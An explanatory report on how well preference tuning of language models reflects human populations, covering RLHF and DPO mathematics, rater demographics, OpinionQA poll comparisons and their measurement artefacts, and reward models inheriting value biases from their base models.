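# How well human feedback data represents people in the preference tuning of language models

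## How preference tuning turns ratings into behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing, mostly from the internet. The resulting *base model* can imitate almost any kind of writing but is awkward to use, since it may answer a question with more questions. Companies therefore train it further, usually starting by having it imitate example answers. The next step is *preference tuning*, in which people compare several responses to the same request and say which is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. After this further training, it is called a *post-trained model*, the kind used in chatbots.

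The people who make the comparisons are *raters* (papers also call them annotators, labellers or crowdworkers). Companies pick a small number of raters, whose choices shape systems that far more people use. This raises the question of *representativeness*, which is how closely the distribution of ratings, or of a model's outputs, matches that of a named human population. The population must be named because ratings that match those of American adults may be far from those of Indian adults. Representativeness depends on how tuning works as well as on who the raters are, so this report explains tuning first.

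### From choices to a reward

The best-known form of preference tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers collected example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user sends) and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, they then had models generate four to nine *candidate responses* and a contractor rank them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

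The researchers trained a *reward model* on those pairs. This second language model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated answers at this stage, so the contractors' rankings affected the language model only through the reward model's scores.

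The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one response to the other. If 70% of raters prefer $A$, the odds are 0.7 to 0.3 and the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A reward model with enough data should learn this gap, because training penalises it for giving a low probability to the choices raters made, and the average penalty is smallest when the predicted share equals the real one. Real reward models can come close. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement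 Learning from Human Feedback*, tested Anthropic's reward models on new comparisons and found the predicted probabilities very accurate for helpfulness, and slightly under-confident when the training data also covered harmlessness.

A gap of 0.85 still leaves out some information, because it is correct both if 70% of people always choose $A$ and 30% always choose $B$, and if every person chooses $A$ 70% of the time.

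### From a reward to a probability

If developers simply maximised the reward, the language model would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the tuned model close to where it began, and a small β lets the reward dominate. The best trade-off has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

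$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$, $\pi^*$ is the tuned model's, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The tuned probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose that in the 70/30 case the starting model is equally likely to write $A$ and $B$. With β = 1, the tuned model favours $A$ by exp(0.85), or 7 to 3, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it favours $A$ by exp(8.5), or about 4,800 to 1. The raters and the reward model are the same in both cases, but if the developer chooses the lower β, the tuned model almost never writes the answer that 30% of raters preferred.

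In general, tuning raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Even a 55/45 split becomes roughly 88/12 at β = 0.1. **A perfectly representative pool of raters can therefore still yield an unrepresentative model.** Sometimes this is desirable. If 70% of raters spot the correct answer to a sum, the model should give it every time. It is much less desirable when the other 30% hold a different and reasonable view.

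The tuned model's behaviour also depends on the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model is ten times as likely to write $B$ as $A$, then at β = 1 the tuned model still writes $B$ about four times in five, even though 70% of the raters prefer $A$.

These figures describe the optimum, which real training only approaches, and real reward models have errors that the optimiser can exploit. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned language models against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar estimates of the language model's improvement up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Hard optimisation therefore amplifies some chance features of the particular sample of ratings.

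Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO for short, which works by turning the solution above around. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley–Terry formula then depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses. Training adjusts the tuned model to make the raters' observed choices as likely as possible. DPO removes the separate reward model and a good deal of engineering, but its optimum is the same. For a 70/30 split, that optimum is again odds of 7/3 raised to the power 1/β.

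### Who the raters were, and who they are now

Three projects from 2022 documented their raters unusually well. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues stated that this group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But both groups came from the same two firms, so this result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

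Anthropic recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and added others from Upwork. It chose which Mechanical Turk workers to keep based on the quality and variety of their writing. At that point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It later relied on about 30 regular workers. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 23 were between 25 and 44, none was over 54, and 20 had at least a college degree.

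In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) collected feedback for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, only from native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. Of these participants, 81% were white.

Even within such narrow pools, people often disagreed. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three responses 67% of the time, and Anthropic's workers agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of comparisons. These measures differ too much to support a ranking of the projects, but they suggest that a 70/30 split is not unusual.

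Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate their models. Of the 50 papers that applied feedback to large language models, nine documented their workforce properly. The review also describes the typical rater as having a Master's degree, which does not fit the surveys above, where 4 of Anthropic's 28 regulars and about a third of Sparrow's raters had a graduate degree. The confusion may come from Mechanical Turk's "Masters" label, which the platform gives to reliable workers.

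In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers developments up to 2026, Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Developers buy it from specialist vendors in weekly batches, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Some also show ordinary users two answers side by side and record which they choose. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. So outsiders cannot compile even simple age and education tables, like those from 2022, for current commercial models.

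Outsiders also don't know how many of the raters are human. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human ratings for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness using a list of written principles. AI feedback has since spread widely because it is cheap, and many teams new to the field use no fresh human data. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown. When a model does the rating, whom the ratings represent depends on the people who wrote its principles and on the text from which it learned what words like "harmful" mean.

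### What raters are for

Whether a pool of 40 contractors is a defect depends on what the raters are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers tend to mix them up.

In the role of *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to the many cases that the designers have no time to look at. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its researchers and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Raters in this role are meant to reproduce the designers' view rather than represent the public, and the designers may overrule them whenever they like.

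Raters may instead supply *evidence*, in which case the choice of raters depends on what the evidence is about. If it concerns a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, developers need people who know the subject. If it concerns harm, they need a wide variety of people, because often only those a response would hurt notice the problem. In both cases, the proportions of different groups in the pool matter little. But if the evidence concerns what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a joke offensive, rating works like an opinion poll. The pool should then mirror the population, and developers should pass on the percentages as well as the majority answer, because disagreement is part of the finding. Coyne classes both Anthropic's 2022 project and Sparrow as evidence.

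The most demanding role is *authority*, in which raters act as a small legislature. Their decisions bind the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. Coyne says this requires raters who are a random or representative selection of the population, and a developer that accepts being bound. To the objection that raters answer to the company that recruits and instructs them, Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies which then supervise those same governments. This shows that such a panel is possible, but none of the 2022 pools resembled one, since each company filtered its raters by its own criteria.

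How to judge the 4,800-to-1 model also depends on the raters' role. If raters hold authority, majority rule is a respectable default, and one could say that the majority won. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the model has lost the division of opinion that the ratings measured. Passing on percentages would not be enough to prevent this, because a low β can later turn an accurate 70% into near-certainty.

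### Where a mismatch can enter

If a model is meant to match some population but doesn't, the cause can be who rates, what raters see, how developers combine the ratings, or the gap between judging and behaving.

Critics usually question who the raters are, and better recruitment addresses this directly, as when the PRISM project sought raters around the world. But the same person may also rate differently under different instructions. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that someone reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. Some of the disagreement between raters may come from interpreting the instructions differently.

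Raters can also choose only among the candidate responses. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often just better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. The candidates usually come from the model in training or a close relative, so they tend to share its tendencies. If both responses to a question about caring for an elderly parent recommend putting one's own career first, a rater who believes in family duty cannot express that view by choosing either, and recruiting a more diverse pool of raters would not help. The prompts further limit which views the data can capture. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

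Combining the ratings involves other decisions besides the choice of β. Each comparison normally counts once, so a worker who does a hundred times as many comparisons as another has a hundred times the influence. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one. At OpenAI, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, so any disagreement on those items, such as a 70/30 split, went unobserved. The reward model could pick up disagreement only by generalising across similar items that different people had judged, and it had no information about which groups held which views.

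The last gap would remain even if everything else were perfect. A rating is a *normative* judgement about which response is better or more fitting, and it may differ from a *descriptive* account of what people do. Someone may prefer the response that recommends forgiving a debt and still collect the debts owed to them. A model tuned on such ratings could accurately reflect what people approve of but predict their behaviour badly.

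Raters also usually judge how an assistant should act, which differs from how a person should act. One of Sparrow's rules forbade it to claim preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. A model that obeys this rule will match no human population on a survey of religious belief, no matter how well its makers choose their raters. Raters can also judge badly by the standard they are meant to apply. Anthropic told its workers that lying is not helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Raters may also show *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text regardless of its quality.

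### Why before-and-after comparisons do not isolate the raters

Giving the same questions to a base model and its post-trained version shows what post-training as a whole has changed, but it doesn't isolate the raters' influence. Many studies make some comparison of this kind. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 because of the example answers, the choice of prompts, the rankings, the reward model's mistakes and the penalty, and because OpenAI mixed some ordinary text prediction back in during the final step. Ouyang and colleagues describe a tuned model's behaviour as a product of the underlying model, the tuning data and the method together.

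Even when preference tuning is the only step and reaches its optimum exactly, someone who sees only the starting and tuned models cannot tell whether a mild majority of raters preferred $A$ to $B$ or nearly all of them did. By the formula for the optimum, the tuned model's odds of $A$ over $B$ divided by the starting model's odds equal exp(reward gap/β). If this ratio is 4,800, the raters could have split 70/30 in favour of $A$ with β at 0.1, or they could equally have been 99.98% in favour of $A$ with β at 1.

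After reinforcement learning, Sparrow scored worse on a test of social stereotypes. The correct answer to the test's ambiguous questions is "I don't know", and Sparrow's accuracy on them fell from 87% to 65%, with errors that tended to follow the stereotype. Glaese and colleagues trace much of this to the tuned model being much less willing to say that it did not know. The raters may only have rewarded answers over non-answers, so the result does not necessarily show that they were prejudiced.

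A cleaner experiment would change only the raters. Ouyang and colleagues did this on a small scale with their reward models. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings were in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The gap of under three points is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening, and a sample of the general public might have produced a larger one.

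## OpinionQA: comparing model opinions with US polls

One way to look for a mismatch is to ask a model questions that pollsters have already asked the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the method that much later work has followed. Its dataset, OpinionQA, is built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Pew's data include each respondent's demographic details, so the researchers could calculate how American adults answered overall and how each of 60 groups answered, such as Republicans, Hindus or widowed people.

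The researchers put the questions to nine models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs released between 2020 and 2022. All nine are now obsolete, so their scores are not evidence about current chatbots. Four were base models. The paper groups the other five as tuned on human feedback, but they were trained with different methods. OpenAI trained two of them, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, to imitate example answers. According to OpenAI's model documentation, people wrote some of these examples, and the rest were model outputs that raters had given the top score. The paper identifies only text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning.

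### From token probabilities to a score

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues gave each model a question with a lettered list of answers and recorded the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token. They ignored all other tokens, excluded the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If a model gave four letters 6%, 24%, 24% and 6%, with the other 40% on other tokens, its opinion distribution would be 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

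To compare this with the human distribution, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by three options costs 0.3, so confusing "a great deal" with "a fair amount" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "not at all". For $N$ ordered options, the distance is

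$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(i) - F_{\text{people}}(i) \right|$$

where $F(i)$ is the share of answers at option $i$ or an earlier one. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the representativeness score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and a model's overall score is the average over all questions. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose that people split 10/40/40/10 on a four-point scale. Their running totals after the first three options are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A model that always chooses option 3 has running totals of 0, 0 and 1. The distance is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77. Other models would do as follows:

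| Model's answers (%) | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 40/40/10/10 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0/0/100/0 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0/0/0/100 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The flat model, which in effect picks answers at random, scores higher than the model that always gives one of the two most popular answers. It also scores higher than the 40/40/10/10 model, which has a believable spread of opinion but leans too far to one side. A score of 0.77 is less impressive than it sounds, because no model can score below 0.50 on this question.

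A high OpinionQA score doesn't show that a model has learned anything about public opinion, and a low score may result from too much certainty as well as from answers that lean the wrong way. Tuning with a low β can make a model too certain and so lower its score, even when the raters are a perfect sample of the public.

### How the tuned models differed

Every one of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's tuned models did worse than its base models, and the loss was uneven:

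| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 (imitation only) | text-davinci-003 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

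The base models fitted moderates and people on low incomes best, whereas text-davinci-003 fitted liberal, wealthy and highly educated people best. The tuned model was further from every group in the table, but it had moved least from liberals and postgraduates, so what is often described as a move towards liberals is only relative. The score for very liberal people fell by 0.057, compared with 0.111 for very conservative people.

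Much of the drop already appears in text-davinci-001, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, so we can't work out from the columns how much each kind of training contributed. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 with moderates, against 0.810 for the untuned version, so tuning does not always cause a large drop.

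The clearest peculiarity of text-davinci-003 was that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. To see which political groups' most common answers the model matched, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each group's answers until nearly all the weight lay on the most common one. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates. A test that checked only the most common answer would therefore have rated the model as very similar to Democrats, even though real Democrats disagree with one another far more than the model's answers suggest.

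The researchers also tried steering, or telling the model which group to speak for. They used 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and described each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical statement, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question they counted only the description that worked best. This inflates the scores, because someone without the poll results couldn't know which description to pick. Most models improved modestly, usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. With steering, text-davinci-003 reached only 0.748 for conservatives and 0.773 for liberals, while the base model davinci reached 0.845 and 0.828.

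### Do the favoured groups look like the raters?

Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the contractors whose feedback was used to train InstructGPT. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, nearly nine in ten had a degree, about three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older.

The match between the raters and the groups whose opinions the tuned model fits best holds for education but mostly not for age. The base model davinci scored 0.795 with people under 30 and 0.770 with those of 65 and over, whereas text-davinci-003 scored 0.700 and 0.698. A shortage of older raters should have widened this gap, but it almost vanished after tuning. The results on religion are also hard to square with the idea that the model picked up its raters' views. Text-davinci-003 fitted agnostics and atheists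 best, although 22% of the contractors who replied to the survey were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, and both countries are strongly religious. The survey didn't ask about religion, politics or income, so nobody can check whether the raters were liberal or well off.

Another reason for caution is that, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI has not published who rated the data for its commercial models, and the raters may not have been the InstructGPT contractors. Even the InstructGPT contractors seldom judged opinions directly, since they labelled only about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content and about 1% as asking for a moral judgement. The base model's own leanings could also explain part of the shift, but testing this would need a different kind of experiment.

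### Do the letters express opinions?

The most damaging criticism is that a model's choice of letter may have little to do with what the option says. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models showed a strong bias towards the letter "A", whatever answer it stood for. When the researchers cancelled this bias by averaging each model's answers over many different orders of the options, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the survey results. GPT-4 resembled people most, but its answers were closer to the survey results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

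This is a serious problem for OpinionQA, because a flat model will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The flat model above scores 0.90 with the group that splits 10/40/40/10 but would score 0.82 with a group that splits 5/15/60/20, even though it has no more in common with the first group than with the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. The base models seemed to best represent moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, who are the groups with the most even answers. They seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and those groups have the least even answers. The researchers suspect that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artefact of such biases.

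Santurkar and colleagues anticipated part of this and repeated their analysis with the options shuffled. The tuned model still did worse, with text-davinci-003 scoring 0.682 overall and the base model davinci scoring 0.804. The gap between the tuned model's scores for very liberal and very conservative people grew slightly, from 0.050 to 0.064. But they used only one random order for each question, which removes less of the bias than averaging over many. Flatness also can't explain a model that puts 99% of its probability on one answer, especially when that answer tends to be the one most liberals and moderates give. The finding about concentration therefore looks solid, the claims about which groups the base models represent look weak, and the political shift falls in between.

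Wording also affects the scores. Adding one line of instructions raised davinci's score with people under 30 from 0.80 to 0.84, a larger change than most of the differences between groups. Santurkar and colleagues point out that order and wording affect human respondents too, but *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that the models' biases generally don't resemble those of people. Later models can have the same problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers dealt with this by reversing the scale for half of the samples.

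The first token may also differ from the answer a model would go on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, warn against relying on it alone, since a tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", which the usual method would count as answer A. One remedy, which *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also discusses, is to supply opening words such as "My answer is" and use the probabilities of the token that follows. This measures the multiple-choice answer more reliably, but it can't show which views a model would express in ordinary conversation.

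### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the letters altogether. They compared base and post-trained versions of three open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Each model answered each question 100 times in its own words without seeing the options, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. A human annotator agreed with this sorting 74% of the time. The questions all had four options, so the published distances convert easily to OpinionQA's scale. These scores average over answers for the general public and for six groups that the models were asked to speak for:

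| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A flat distribution would have scored 0.81, so the base models beat random guessing and the post-trained ones, at best, equalled it. The setup is too different to compare these scores directly with those from 2023, but post-trained models again did worse than base models, and this time option order can't be the reason. Post-trained models also gave far more repetitive answers, even with the randomness of their output turned up. They showed differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans at roughly twice their real size, while the base models showed them at about 70% of their real size.

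Post-training includes stages other than preference tuning, and Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured each stage's effect in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another, and checked how often each answer came up. They defined error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated probabilities. For OLMo 2, an open model whose intermediate stages are public, the error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after imitation of example answers, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO, the preference tuning stage, accounts for a little under half of the increase. Mistral 7B, whose makers describe no RLHF stage, showed the same problem. The choices were artificial and involved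 no opinions, so the narrowing can occur without any bias in what raters believe.

Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions, with personas built from six demographic traits. When they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, 57% of the question-persona pairs produced the same answer every time. Each persona stands for many people who share those traits but disagree, so its answers should vary, though an individual's might well be that consistent. Pooling the answers of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46 against Pew's results, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o to state the percentages directly.

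Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found the same contrast in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, which compared GPT-4o-mini with a US election survey of about 60,000 adults, using 84 questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking the model for percentages was more accurate than having it simulate individuals in 77% of the combinations of question and group, and the simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored the equivalent of 0.91 when it estimated percentages. Tuned models can therefore estimate how opinion divides quite well but fail to reproduce that division in their own answers. Outside researchers cannot compare the leading commercial models before and after tuning, because the base versions are not public.

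Models can also be trained directly to match the distribution of people's answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama and Mistral families on 3,229 Pew questions from polls that OpinionQA doesn't use. The models learned to predict the percentage of each group that gave each answer, rather than which answer was preferred. On OpinionQA, guessing that every answer was equally common gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the real results. Before fine-tuning, telling the models which group to speak for brought the distance to 0.173 for the weakest model and 0.138 for the strongest. After fine-tuning, the four models ranged from 0.106 to 0.094. They also improved on groups absent from the training data, such as particular age bands, and on questions from a different polling organisation.

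This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from what developers train models to do, since the same kind of base model gets much closer to the public when its training rewards predicting the correct percentages. But the test only measures how well a model predicts survey answers, and a chatbot trained this way might not be a good assistant. Even after this training, the best model's distance from the public was about three times the 0.031 difference between two samples of real respondents.

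## Reward models: separating the raters' values from the base model's

In RLHF, ratings affect the language model only through the reward model, but the reward model may reflect more than the raters' values because developers build it from an existing language model. They take that model, usually a post-trained one, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, and train the result on ratings. The reward model therefore starts with everything the language model had learned about words such as "freedom" and "family". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this remains after training.

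### Scoring every one-word answer

They used a method from an earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A complete ranking is feasible because Google's Gemma 2 models have only about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom".

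To see whether the pattern was general, Christian and colleagues took ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They looked up the answers in a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value: *agency*, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion*, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship).

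For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, between the usual benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5) effects. Both families favoured communion words in their ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

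A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so this difference is weak evidence about the models' values.

The ten models also differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. So the researchers compared the language models directly, using the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma assigned to the same words. They found the same split in both the post-trained versions and the base models. The base models matter most because Meta and Google had already tuned the post-trained versions, which could therefore carry the values of earlier raters.

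They also treated Llama as if it were a preference-tuned version of Gemma, and used the relation behind DPO to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. They weighted this reward to ignore tokens that neither model was likely to write. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

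### Training on identical ratings

In the cleanest test of the base model's influence, Christian and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama 3.2 3B and another from Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

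They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. Changing the dataset made little difference, but adding data helped, and they estimate that closing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. That much data did not close the gap for a third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma model did. A striking gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text and may have preserved its associations too, so this result is weaker evidence that more data doesn't help.

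Tens of thousands of ratings can leave the difference in place because a rating teaches a reward model only about the ways in which the two responses differ. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference datasets often express nearly the same values. The study tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training the models to imitate example answers largely set those positions, and standard preference tuning usually changed them much less. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired responses clearly differed in values, preference tuning did shift the models' positions. Ratings can therefore override the values a model inherits, but only if the responses being compared differ in those values.

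The training method also matters. In one set of runs by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO raised the average probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 20 percentage points, while DPO raised it by 1. Both methods used the same preference data, so the difference can't come from the raters.

In RLHF, the base model's values can enter twice, through the starting model's probabilities and through the reward. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers, but the reward model has inherited a tendency to overrate one by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the tuned model would favour that answer by exp(2), or about 7 to 1, even if the starting model was equally likely to write either.

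### Whose opinions the scores match

Agency and communion are a long way from the opinions in a poll. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied OpinionQA's approach to seven open reward models, with most of the data gathered in 2024. Each model scored every answer option for 493 of the questions. Elle turned the scores into a distribution with the softmax function,

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

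where $r(q,c)$ is the reward for answer $c$ to question $q$, and compared the result with the polls using the Wasserstein score. This avoids a problem with chatbots, since a reward model can't refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format.

This measure has its own problem, because the result depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. If the scores for four options are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distribution is roughly 21/24/26/29, which would score 0.88 against a public that splits 10/40/40/10. Multiplying the scores by ten keeps the options in the same order, but the distribution becomes 3/9/24/64 and scores 0.67. A developer could cancel that change by using a β ten times as large.

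The fit depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. The ranking of groups was more stable across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and also fitted those with incomes below $30,000 well. They fitted some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

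This pattern is closer to that of the base models in OpinionQA, which best matched moderates and people on low incomes, than to that of text-davinci-003. Inheritance from the base model would explain the resemblance. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that near-even answers also make a model seem to represent these groups, and Elle's method doesn't rule out that explanation.

Elle also prompted the models to speak for a particular group, in the same three ways as Santurkar and colleagues. The effect sizes were only 0.064 to 0.148, and the models usually matched a group better without the prompt.

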